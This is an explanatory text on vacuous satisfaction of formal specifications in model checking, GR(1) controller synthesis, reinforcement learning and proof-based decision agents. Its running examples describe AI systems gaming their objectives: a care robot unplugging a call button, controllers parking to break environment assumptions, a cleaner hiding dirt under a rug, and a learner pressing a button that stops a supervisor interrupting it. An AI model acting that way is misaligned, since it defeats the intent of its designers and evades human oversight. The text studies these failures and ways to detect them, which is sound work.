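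The idea of checking whether each part matters also applies to specifications written as programs. Suppose a program sorts lists, and a checker verifies that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Tests might run every line of the sorting program and still leave some branch of the checker unused. Measuring how much of the sorting program the tests cover wouldn't reveal this gap, because that program needn't contain anything that corresponds to "the same items".

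### Checking a formula without a model

All of these checks need a system, but a robot's designers may start with only a list of formulas and use a program to build a policy from them. Fisman and colleagues therefore define inherent vacuity, a property of the formula alone. A formula is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its strengthening mutants.

For example, a home might write

G(night → F visit) ∧ G(¬night → F visit)

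This formula is equivalent to GF visit because it is always either night or not night. In every model, "night" has no effect on whether the formula is true. Two people who wrote the day rule and the night rule separately might not notice this.

A formula can also be defined as inherently vacuous if every model that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent, although this one looks weaker because a different part could be idle in each model. If no part is idle everywhere, then each part matters in some model that satisfies the formula. These models can be treated as one system that may start in any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters in it, so not every model satisfies the formula vacuously.

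They also consider *weakening* a formula, which detects rules that follow from the others. Earlier work found that 9 of the 17 formulas for a real hardware block were redundant. A redundant rule is sometimes worth keeping. For example, the home may plan to add a deadline to the night rule later, and would then want the two rules separate. But a program that builds a policy runs faster on the simpler version and produces a smaller system.

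The care robot's formula is not inherently vacuous, because it is equivalent to neither G ¬call nor GF help. But the framework also includes a stricter test, which a formula fails if some system could satisfy one of its mutants. The care robot's formula fails this test because a robot could satisfy GF help by visiting constantly, and could satisfy G ¬call by unplugging the call button if it can reach the plug. An engineer can check for the second possibility before building anything by giving the planner G ¬call as a goal. If the planner finds a policy, the robot can unplug the button.

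The drawback is that the check produces many warnings, since most conditional rules have some trivial way to comply. Sometimes a warning leads to a change that the tool didn't propose. For example, Fisman and colleagues discuss a rule that every request is eventually followed by one of two kinds of grant. The rule would still be achievable if either kind were dropped, and a warning about this might make the writer realise that they wanted both.

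### How hard each question is

How much computation vacuity checking takes depends heavily on which question the engineer asks. For comparison, the usual method of model checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula. Models are usually far larger than formulas, so model size matters more.

| Question | Work required |
|---|---|
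| Is one mention of a fact idle in this model? | One more model check |
| Are all mentions of a fact idle together, for an LTL formula? | One more model check, with an extra variable |
| The same for a CTL formula | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Which sets of n smallest parts are idle together? | Up to 3ⁿ model checks |
| Is one mention idle on a set of test runs? | Polynomial time |
| Is an LTL formula inherently vacuous? | Polynomial memory, as for satisfiability |
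| The same, when the environment controls some facts | Doubly exponential time, as for realisability |

The CTL row comes from *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, in which Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the repair for repeated facts fails once formulas mix A and E. Their definition of vacuity avoids this problem, and for formulas that use only A, checking for vacuity is no harder than checking the formula itself. Most safety rules for a robot use only A, since they concern what must happen on every trace.

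### Formulas that pass and are still wrong

A formula can pass all these checks and still fail to express what its writer wanted. The earlier formula ¬lift W confirm, for "the robot doesn't lift the resident until a nurse confirms", is an example. Its mutants are G ¬lift, "the robot never lifts", and a formula that requires confirmation at the first moment. If the robot sometimes lifts, and the nurse sometimes confirms later than the first moment, both mutants fail and no part is idle. But the formula still allows a second lift without a new confirmation. The tool might return "–, confirm, lift" as a witness, which doesn't reveal this problem because it contains only one lift.

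Certora warns that a vacuity check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers. A complementary method changes the system instead of the formula. Ball and Kupferman call a state of the model covered if changing the value of a fact there makes the formula false. Here, the engineer could alter the model so that the robot makes a second, unconfirmed lift. The formula would still hold, which shows that it does not forbid such lifts. This method is useful because, as Ball and Kupferman point out, the designer often writes the specification, so behaviour that the specification misses has probably escaped the designer too.

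Neither method detects a formula that means the opposite of what the home wants. Suppose an engineer writes G(call → G ¬help), "after a call, help never comes", and a planner has the robot make rounds until the first call and then stay away. "Help" matters because calls occur, and "call" matters because the robot visits before the first one. If we change the model so that the robot comes after a call, the formula fails, so those states are covered too. The tool therefore reports a non-vacuous pass. But the interesting witness for "help" must contain a call that nobody answers, and an engineer who reads it has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

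## Controllers that succeed by making their assumptions fail

In reactive synthesis, nobody designs the controller by hand. An engineer writes a formula, and a program either builds a controller that satisfies it or reports that none exists. The formula usually has the form

assumptions → guarantees

where the assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe what the controller must achieve in return. Many reasonable tasks are impossible without assumptions, since a door that never opens would defeat any delivery robot. But → is material implication, so a controller can also satisfy the formula by making an assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers.

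### The fragment GR(1)

Synthesis from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Robotics researchers therefore often use GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a fragment of LTL that needs only singly exponential time. Assumptions and guarantees in GR(1) come in three kinds:

- initial conditions, which restrict how a run may start
- safety conditions, which restrict every step
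- liveness conditions of the form GF p, "p holds again and again, forever"

The care robot's G(call → F help) has none of these forms. An engineer can still express it by adding a variable "owed", which a call turns on and help turns off, and requiring GF ¬owed. In *Spectra*, a paper on a specification language for synthesis, Maoz and Ringert (2019) provide ready-made patterns for such cases and note that GR(1) can express most of the Dwyer catalogue.

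Tools usually use a strict version of the implication, which requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has met its initial and safety assumptions. Under the plain implication, a robot that could force an assumption to fail tomorrow could drop a resident today, which the strict version forbids. The strict version still releases the controller from its liveness guarantees if one of the environment's liveness assumptions fails, so a robot that makes one fail must stay safe but can stop working.

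### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two robots in a maze of six cells. Each robot has two corners that it should keep visiting.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | our robot's corner | free | other robot's corner |
| Lower row | other robot's corner and start | free | our robot's corner and start |

Walls separate the two rows on the left and right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. In each round, the other robot moves at most one cell, and then ours responds. Neither robot can enter an occupied cell.

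The tool builds a controller for our robot only and treats the other robot as the environment. If the other robot stopped in the middle column forever, no controller could succeed. The specification therefore assumes that the other robot visits both its corners infinitely often, and requires ours to do the same if that assumption holds.

In the intended behaviour, our robot waits at the lower right until the other robot has moved to the upper row. Our robot then moves to the middle and waits until the other reaches the upper right. The way is clear, so our robot goes up and across to the upper left. The return trip works the same way.

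The synthesis tool slugs produced something else:

- If the other robot doesn't move at once, ours enters the middle and stays there forever. The other robot now has a wall above it and our robot beside it, so it never reaches the upper right.
- If the other robot moves into the middle at once, ours waits for it to continue to the upper row, then goes to the lower left and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that corner.

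In both cases the assumption is false, so the implication is true even though the robot never visits the upper left. Unlike the disabled-button calculation, this example has no rewards or travel penalties. The tool only has to find a controller that satisfies the formula, and a controller that keeps the robot parked satisfies it.

The algorithm works backwards and collects the positions from which the robot can win. A position qualifies if the robot can force its way to a goal, or if it can keep the environment from reaching one of the environment's goals. The ordinary algorithm doesn't record which reason applies, so the controller it extracts may block the environment instead of reaching a goal.

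### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After any finite run that the controller allows, the environment must still be able to continue in a way that meets all its liveness assumptions. The controller doesn't have to make the environment meet them. The other robot may still stand still forever, in which case ours doesn't have to reach its corners. But ours may not park where the other has to pass.

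When the only assumption is GF call, non-conflictingness amounts to AG EF call. The robot that answered one call and then unplugged the button violates this formula.

No condition on single traces can express this requirement. Consider two care homes. In the first, the button works, and the resident may call or not at every moment. In the second, the button is dead, so the only trace is –, –, – and so on forever. The first home also has this trace, because the resident might never call. A system meets a condition on traces if all of its traces do, so the second home meets every such condition that the first meets. An LTL formula is a condition on single traces, so adding one to the specification can't replace non-conflictingness.

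The extra requirement adds less computation than we might expect. The ordinary GR(1) algorithm has three levels of nested loops, which repeat calculations on sets of states until the sets stop changing. The new algorithm has four. The added level keeps a state only if some path from it still leads to our robot's own goal. That alone would allow our robot to reach its goals while blocking the other robot, so where necessary the method adds the environment's goals to our robot's list. This doesn't change the implication, because "if A, then G" is equivalent to "if A, then A and G".

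For a model with n states and d levels of this kind, the number of steps grows as n to the power d/2, rounded up. This gives n² for both three levels and four. The running times still differ, as tests on larger mazes showed:

| Columns × rows | Ordinary controller | Non-conflicting controller |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
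| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every ordinary controller in the table blocks the other robot. Much of the difference in size is because parking is simpler than sharing a maze. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version in which the other robot could jump over ours, which made blocking impossible. The ordinary controller for the 3 × 20 maze then had 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one.

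A non-conflicting controller can still cause a deadlock if its model of the environment is inaccurate. Suppose the other robot has reached the upper row but must return to the lower left to recharge before continuing to the upper right. Our robot is waiting in the middle for it to reach the upper right, so neither can proceed. The controller still counts as non-conflicting because, in the model, the other robot could go straight to the upper right.

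### Testing a specification before building anything

An engineer can check for this problem before synthesizing a controller. A specification is non-well-separated if the system can force the environment's assumptions to fail. To test for this, the engineer replaces the guarantees, which are the whole consequent, with "false" and uses the synthesis tool to check whether the system can still win. The changed specification is a strengthening mutant that the system can satisfy only by breaking an assumption.

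The test considers the starting state and every state that the environment could reach under its own rules. The specification would therefore fail the test even if a care robot could not get to the plug until a visitor moved a chair.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran their version of the test on 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was common. Their tools also compute a strategy the system can use to force the assumptions to fail, and a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions sufficient for this failure. If the care robot's specification had ten assumptions and the robot could reach the plug, the core might be GF call alone.

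One repair is to choose assumptions that the system can't break. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) study how to make an unimplementable specification implementable by adding an assumption. They want the assumption to be as weak as possible and to constrain only the environment, meaning that some environment can satisfy it whatever the system does.

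Their example is a device that must grant every request at some later moment, but must not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal or another grant. This is impossible if the environment keeps sending cancel signals. Assuming that there are no cancel signals makes the task possible, but this is too crude because the resulting system would ignore the signal. A better assumption is that after each request, there is eventually a moment with no cancel signal or with a grant. The environment can always satisfy this by no longer sending cancel signals.

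GF call breaks Chatterjee and colleagues' rule if the robot can unplug the button. The assumption GF(call ∨ unplugged) obeys it, because a resident with a working button can call and a resident with a dead one has nothing left to do. Suppose the robot's guarantees are to answer every call and to deliver medicine again and again. This is the least that the robot can get away with:

| Assumption | Ordinary synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
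|---|---|---|
| None | Unplug the button, deliver medicine | Unplug the button, deliver medicine |
| GF call | Unplug the button, then do nothing | Answer calls and deliver medicine while calls keep coming |
| GF(call ∨ unplugged) | Unplug the button, deliver medicine | Unplug the button, deliver medicine |

Adding the assumption that the resident will keep calling makes ordinary synthesis worse, because once the button is dead, the robot no longer has to make its medicine round either. The repaired assumption restores the medicine round but doesn't protect the button. Non-conflictingness protects the button only if the engineer has declared calls as an assumption that the robot could break. The well-separation test has the same limitation, because a specification with no assumptions gives the robot none to break and therefore passes. In that case the engineer needs the earlier check, which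 gives a planner G ¬call as a goal.

### Controllers that choose not to block

A specification that fails the test can still have a well-behaved controller. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, show how to synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions, even when they could. Not every specification has such a "kind" controller, so an engineer may still have to rewrite the assumptions or accept a controller that sometimes blocks them.

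Other researchers have changed what counts as success. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, a 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues, addresses this question, and Majumdar and colleagues compare their method with several alternatives. Cooperative reactive synthesis first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. No such controller exists in the maze, because the other robot can stand still. The method then falls back on a controller that meets its guarantees if the environment cooperates in the right way.

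Obliging games also require the controller to leave the environment a way to succeed, but the controller must meet its guarantees even when the environment breaks the assumptions. No controller can do this in the maze, because the other robot can occupy the middle column forever.

Assume-admissible synthesis relies on the environment to avoid strategies that are clearly worse for its own goals than another strategy. Majumdar and colleagues consider this a stronger requirement than their own, which is only that the environment meets its liveness assumptions if nothing prevents it. The weaker requirement suits a care home better, since residents don't choose their calls strategically. However, all three alternatives accept a wider range of formulas than GR(1).

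### Robots that stop trying

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem while synthesising supervisors for robots. A supervisor activates capabilities, such as moving or grabbing, and chooses the next one when the robot reports success or failure. The tasks were a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated household delivery and a quadcopter flight.

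If every attempt to move fails, the robot can't deliver anything, so the specification needs to allow for failure somehow. An obvious assumption is

GF(move → X done)

which means that again and again, if the robot tries to move, it succeeds at the next step. Unfortunately, the implication is also true at every step when the robot isn't trying to move. In the delivery task, the robot must log each failure before it tries again. The environment can therefore make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption during the logging steps. The tool correctly reports that no controller exists. Here the environment gets the benefit of vacuous truth.

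Conner and colleagues tried the natural repair of adding a variable, "pending", that turns on when the robot tries to move and stays on until a move succeeds. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X done), which the logging steps no longer satisfy. A controller now exists, but a move can succeed only if the robot attempts one. After one failure the robot can stop trying to move, which leaves "pending" on forever and breaks the assumption, so the robot no longer has to deliver. In one of the resulting controllers, the robot can get stuck repeatedly trying to put an item down and never move again.

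Requiring the robot to retry doesn't help if the requirement is another liveness guarantee. Conner and colleagues added GF(¬pending ∨ move) for the delivery task and got a controller with the same states and transitions as before, because the robot doesn't have to meet this guarantee either when the assumption is broken.

They used two checks. The well-separation test examines the specification before synthesis. Afterwards, an audit treats the controller as a graph and searches for traps, which are loops from which no path leads to the goal. It also looks for deadlocks and for violations of the rules about activating capabilities. With the "pending" assumption, the results were:

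| Task | Well-separation test | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with possible failures | fails | passes |
| River crossing | fails | passes |
| Household delivery | fails | trap in all 44 runs |
| Household delivery with doors to open | fails | trap |
| Quadcopter | fails | trap |

In the coffee machine and river crossing tasks, the system could break an assumption, but the controllers that slugs produced left the goal reachable. So failing the test doesn't prove that a particular controller is bad.

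The test also gave a harmless warning about the delivery specification, which assumed that the robot never carries two items at once. The robot's own rules forbid grabbing with full hands, but the test removes those rules along with the system's other guarantees, so it found that two grabs in a row would break the assumption. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one, and compared seven pairs of specifications. Slugs produced the same controller for both specifications in each pair, and the warning disappeared. Five of the rewritten specifications passed the test. The two with "pending" still failed for their original reason, and their controllers kept the same traps.

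The test can also be slow. For a hand-written specification of the delivery task with doors, slugs took about 65 minutes to determine that a controller existed, but the test was still running after 12 hours. Gorenstein and colleagues' heuristics for quickly detecting non-well-separation could help in such cases.

Conner and colleagues recommend a different formulation that makes no assumption about success and weakens the guarantee to "again and again, the robot reaches its goal or an attempt fails". Without the "pending" variable, this version gave working controllers in every comparison, and two of them flew the quadcopter. But a robot whose attempts keep failing forever satisfies the guarantee without reaching the goal. The guarantee itself allows this outcome and the robot hasn't broken any assumption, so neither non-conflictingness nor a kind controller would help.

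The forklift robot in Maoz and Ringert's *Spectra* paper has a guarantee of the same type. They wanted the forklift to keep delivering cargo, but obstacles could make that impossible, so the guarantee requires that, again and again, it drops off its cargo, meets a low obstacle or has its emergency switch pressed. The forklift can satisfy this forever by standing in front of a low, immovable obstacle.

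Conner and colleagues' audit doesn't show why a goal is unreachable, so an engineer still has to find out whether a trap comes from a broken assumption or a weak guarantee. A controller can also pass the audit if it has a loop with an exit that the robot might never take. The audit also checks only the goal it is given. It would flag the parked robot in the maze, which never reaches the upper left, but if the goal is to deliver medicine, it would pass a care robot that unplugs the call button and keeps delivering.

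## Learned policies that never trigger the clause

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. It runs many episodes, receives a numerical reward in each, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. To guide this process with a formula, an engineer usually has to convert the formula into a reward, and the usual conversions give as much reward for avoiding a call as for answering one.

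### From a formula to a reward

An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't depend on whether the robot still has to visit someone. A tracker that updates at every step can supply that information. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, by Lorenzo Bacchiani, uses progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

| What happens | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
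|---|---|
| – | G(call → F help) |
| call | F help ∧ G(call → F help) |
| – | F help ∧ G(call → F help) |
| help | G(call → F help) |

The right-hand column contains only two different formulas, so the tracker needs two states, "nothing owed" and "help owed". *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines a reward machine, a tracker of this kind with a reward attached to each transition. The learner observes the tracker's state along with the robot's surroundings, so it can learn to act differently when help is owed.

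With a sparse acceptance reward, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the formula. With a shaped reward, it also receives rewards along the way for progress towards satisfying the formula. Infinite traces have no end, so methods for them give a reward when the tracker passes through certain "accepting" states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, with a suitable reward of this type, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

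That is all the guarantee covers. The tracker ends the night in "nothing owed" if the robot answers a call, and it never leaves that state if the robot unplugs the button at dusk. The robot gets the full acceptance reward either way, so more training won't teach it to prefer answering calls to unplugging the button.

### Two routes across the ice

Bacchiani shows this on FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The formula is

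F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

where "act" and "reset" are labels on squares of the grid. The last clause means that an agent that steps on "act" must later visit "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses "act" and then "reset", and the other never touches "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

Bacchiani uses the strengthening mutant to find out whether "reset" mattered on a path. This mutant replaces "reset" with "false", which turns the last clause into G ¬act. The path that avoids "act" satisfies the mutant, so "reset" did not matter there. The other path violates the mutant.

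The conditional vacuity score extends this test from a path to a policy. It is the proportion of a policy's successful traces on which the part was idle:

V = 1 − Pr(the part mattered, given that the trace satisfies the formula)

The score is undefined for a policy that never succeeds. A learner can score high without having had a choice, so Bacchiani also computes an environmental floor, the lowest score any policy could achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. The floor for "reset" is 0 because one of the two paths uses it.

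To see how the two numbers work for "help" in the care robot's formula, suppose a resident with a working button calls on half of all nights, and the robot must satisfy the formula every night.

| Home and robot | Score | Floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working button, robot answers calls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Working button, robot unplugs it at dusk | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No button, robot stays docked | 1 | 1 | 0 |

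The last two robots have the same score, but only the one that unplugs the button scores above its floor. An engineer should change that robot's training and repair the model of the home that has no button.

### What the training runs produced

Bacchiani trained policies on FrozenLake with three rewards (the task reward alone, sparse acceptance and shaped acceptance), using 50 random seeds for each. Bacchiani then calculated each policy's excess, which is its score minus the average score of the other policies with nearly the same success rate and task reward. A positive excess means that the policy left "reset" idle more than those other policies did.

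| Reward | Mean excess | 95% interval | Policies that avoid "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward alone | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped acceptance | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column follows from the others. The grid is deterministic, so each policy follows a single path and scores 0 or 1, and these counts reproduce all three means. One policy trained on the task reward never satisfied the formula. Sparse acceptance produced the most policies that avoided "act", but nearly half of the policies trained with shaping also never stepped on it, so their perfect scores don't show whether they would go on to "reset" after "act".

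The two acceptance rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap between them must come from which of these equally good policies the learner settles on. One plausible reason is that an early episode that reaches "act" gets no reward under sparse acceptance unless it also reaches "reset", so paths that avoid "act" are rewarded sooner.

The effect persisted when Bacchiani changed the learning algorithm and the size of the rewards, but it appeared in only one environment. In an office task where the agent could fetch coffee or mail first, each order went unused in about half of the runs, and the choice of reward made no clear difference. Sparse acceptance can also fail to produce any satisfying policy, vacuous or not. On a grid of coloured squares, it produced none in 28 runs, some of them two million episodes long, while shaping succeeded in all 28 of its runs.

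In Taxi, another standard problem, entering a maintenance-warning state created a duty to revisit a certain location. Under all three rewards, every policy learned to deliver the passenger and none entered the warning state, so the duty never arose. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment and advises engineers not to credit the training. However, the evidence comes from only 15 policies, five for each reward. A floor of 1 would be stronger evidence because it would also cover policies that nobody trained.

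### Deleting the clause and retraining

To find out whether a clause influenced training, an engineer might delete it, retrain and compare the policies. Bacchiani proves that this experiment can fail even when the reward works as intended.

A policy that is certain to satisfy a formula is also certain to satisfy any weaker formula that follows from it. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal for both formulas under sparse acceptance. On FrozenLake, deleting the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole, and both eight-move paths are optimal before and after the deletion. If the learner switches paths, it may only have broken the tie differently.

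The same holds for the shaped reward, which assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation and gives the agent the change in Φ at every step. Over an episode, these rewards add up to (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + ..., which simplifies to the last potential minus the first. The first doesn't depend on the policy, and the last depends only on whether the trace satisfied the formula. The expected total is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the probability of success, so the policies that maximise that probability also maximise the shaped reward.

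The theorem requires a policy that is certain to succeed. Suppose every trip to the resident carries a small risk of a breakdown that would prevent the medicine round. Then no policy is certain to both answer calls and deliver medicine, and deleting the duty to answer calls could change which policy is best.

Retraining on weakened versions of a formula often can't show which part mattered, because the versions are equivalent. Weakening G(call → F help), for example, means replacing "call" with "false" or "help" with "true", and either change makes the whole formula a tautology. Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications for such problems. Of the 4,526 places where a part could be weakened, 3,482 gave a version that matched one from weakening another part, and only 631, about 14%, passed every check. The checks examine only the formulas, so they measure how often the experiment would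 be badly designed, not how often learned policies are vacuous.

As a control, Bacchiani trained one group of FrozenLake policies to visit "act" and another to avoid it. Neither goal implies the other, and both allow the same task reward. All 50 runs in each group achieved that group's goal. The difference between the squares the two groups visited measured 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026 for chance variation, so the measurement can detect an effect of training. However, the test is easy because policies that achieve incompatible goals have to behave differently, and it doesn't measure how much a clause like the reset rule contributes.

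All of these environments are small enough for a program to compute the best policy and the floor exactly. Bacchiani expects that engineers could estimate a larger system's vacuity score from sampled episodes but would need approximate methods for the floor. Neither has been tried here on policies that use neural networks or control continuous movement.

### Rewards for letting time pass

Some methods give rewards throughout the episode, which can also encourage the agent to prolong it. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) studies a device that gives a bonus r at every step where the tracker is in an accepting state. Under the rule "if you are at a tree, don't cut wood", a merchant in a computer game receives r at every step away from the trees. In the paper's experiments, learners went round in cycles to prolong the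 episode.

In the worked example, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. The merchant can obey the rule and trade, break it and trade more, or stay among bandits and make up to 15 hopeless attempts to escape, collecting a bonus r for each attempt. Obeying the rule beats breaking it only if r is above 103.1, and trading beats staying only if r is below 60.0, so no bonus meets both conditions.

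This calculation withholds r for only one step after a violation, but strictly, an "always" formula stays false once the merchant has broken it. If the merchant loses r for the rest of the episode, any r above 22.0 deters the violation. But with r above 21.6, the merchant gains by making some hopeless attempts before setting off, so it would obey and still waste time.

Neufeld and colleagues replace the bonus with a penalty for each violation, so waiting earns nothing. This works because the merchant can affect how long the episode lasts. In an episode of fixed length, giving a reward of r for every step without a violation and subtracting r for every step with one differ only by a constant, so both rank policies in the same order. A care robot on a fixed shift would behave the same under either scheme. It would still unplug the button whenever that loses less reward than answering, since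 neither unplugging nor answering incurs a penalty.

Separate penalties do help with backup rules, which add nothing when they are in the same formula as the main rule. Neufeld and colleagues give the merchant a penalty of 5 for entering the bandit area and 120 for not surrendering the goods if bandits attack there, so the second rule still affects a merchant who has to cross the area.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend the fines to neural networks that play Pac-Man. They note that a recent method for training neural networks on LTL formulas still rewards compliance, so it can lead to the same procrastination. Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a version that treats each rule as a separate objective. Optimal behaviour in this version provably minimises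 violations when the rules don't conflict, but a robot can also minimise violations by unplugging the button.

### Rules that the learner switches off

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes learners that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a "vegan" Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, except to protect itself when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the learner can score more by seeking out orange ghosts.

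In Alcaraz's remedy, the learner estimates how likely each action is to make a rule inapplicable. It counts as responsible if a different action would have made this less likely. The simplest version ranks actions by three criteria in strict order: fewest violations, fewest breaches of rules that the learner made inapplicable, and highest reward. Pac-Man can still eat an orange ghost that corners it, but eating one that it approached for that purpose counts against it.

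This works better for prohibitions than for duties to respond. When Pac-Man eats a ghost, the breach is visible whether or not the rule applied. The care robot is clearly responsible for unplugging the call button, but after that there are no calls, so there are no unanswered calls to count. The engineer would have to define a breach by whether the resident needed help, and find a way to detect that need without the button.

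Learners find such tricks without guidance. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a simulated cleaner for squares that a sensor didn't register as dirty. The cleaner could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. After 500 episodes, the learned policy covered two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added demonstrations of cleaning without these tricks and a penalty that had to name two tricks in advance, covering dirt and ending the episode while holding it. The new policy delivered two patches and covered none, though it still picked up a third and never delivered it.

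### Paying for calls

Rewarding the learner for using an idle clause is the obvious fix, but it can backfire. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that might close its eyes if rewarded for not seeing messes, or create more messes if rewarded for cleaning them up.

Using the vacuity score to choose between policies carries the same risk. Suppose again that the care robot can provoke a call by moving the resident's water. A robot that does this every night and then helps has a score of 0, so the floor drops to 0 as well. A robot that waits for genuine calls still scores 0.5 and now looks worse. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that triggers the clause when two policies otherwise perform equally. That is sensible on FrozenLake, where stepping on "act" harms nobody, but a resident's call usually means something is wrong.

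A bonus for answering calls can't easily avoid this. As with the earlier rewards for quiet nights, the robot leaves both the button and the water alone only if the net value of an answered call is almost the same as the value of a quiet night.

Rewarding progress causes a similar problem if the robot never loses points for moving backward. A robot that earns a point whenever it moves from "help owed" to "nothing owed" gains from every call it provokes. Deducting a point when the call arrives cancels this gain, as in potential-based shaping, but then answering calls and preventing them score equally again. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent playing the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward that assigned value to an intermediate step. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

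Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, use a carefully sized bonus of this kind to train a language model to answer a question, argue against its own answer and then settle on a final one. A correct first answer earns 1, and a correct final answer normally earns another 1. If the first answer and the argument against it are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2. The total is 2 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to correct it, whereas a reward of 3 for the corrected answer would have encouraged deliberate mistakes.

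The engineer can instead supply the triggers from outside, as Bacchiani recommends for testing. Some episodes could begin with a call already active, so the robot practices answering calls without being rewarded for causing them. These episodes don't teach the robot to leave the button alone, because the call has already arrived. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) shows how to label each rule as active, satisfied or inactive at every step. These labels would show how often an ordinary episode tests the rule.

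In one of Bacchiani's environments, the agent could press a button that stopped a supervisor from interrupting it. To rule this out, the formula has to mention the button. With the task reward alone, the learned policy pressed it in 47 of 50 runs. When the formula included G ¬pressed, no policy learned with either acceptance reward pressed it, but the agent reached its goal only half the time because the supervisor sometimes stopped it.

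## Agents that evaluate actions by proving conditionals

An agent can have a correctly written payoff and still choose badly if it compares its options by proving material implications about them. In the earlier cases the formula required less than the home wanted, but here the error is in how the agent works out "if I do this, I get that."

The agents in question know their own program and the program of the world around them. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a forum post by Vladimir Slepnev, sets out an early version. The world is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff, and nothing in it is random. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

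take a → payoff u

and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. The proofs are usually in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs, including the agent's own.

This design is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where it sits in the world. Suppose two copies of one program play a game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed defects, since that always adds 1. An agent that searches for proofs can prove "cooperate → 2" and "defect → 1", because both programs give the same output, and so cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the proof handles the difficult task of finding every copy.

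But a deterministic agent takes only one action. For every other action the antecedent is false, so the implication is true whatever payoff is in the consequent.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. The world pays whatever the agent takes. The agent's program is:

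1. For a limited time, look for proofs of "(take 5 → payoff x) and (take 10 → payoff y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up with x greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

Given enough time, the agent takes 5, even though its procedure looks safe. The reason is Löb's theorem. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P. So the system can prove that conditional only for statements that it can also prove.

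Let S be the statement "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0."

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. With enough time, the agent finds that proof, or another one with x greater than y. Either way it takes 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs, so the system can prove step 5 itself.
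7. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
8. The agent finds a suitable proof and takes 5.

Every statement the agent proves here is true. The agent's choice of 5 makes "taking 10 yields 0" true, so thinking for longer won't expose a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

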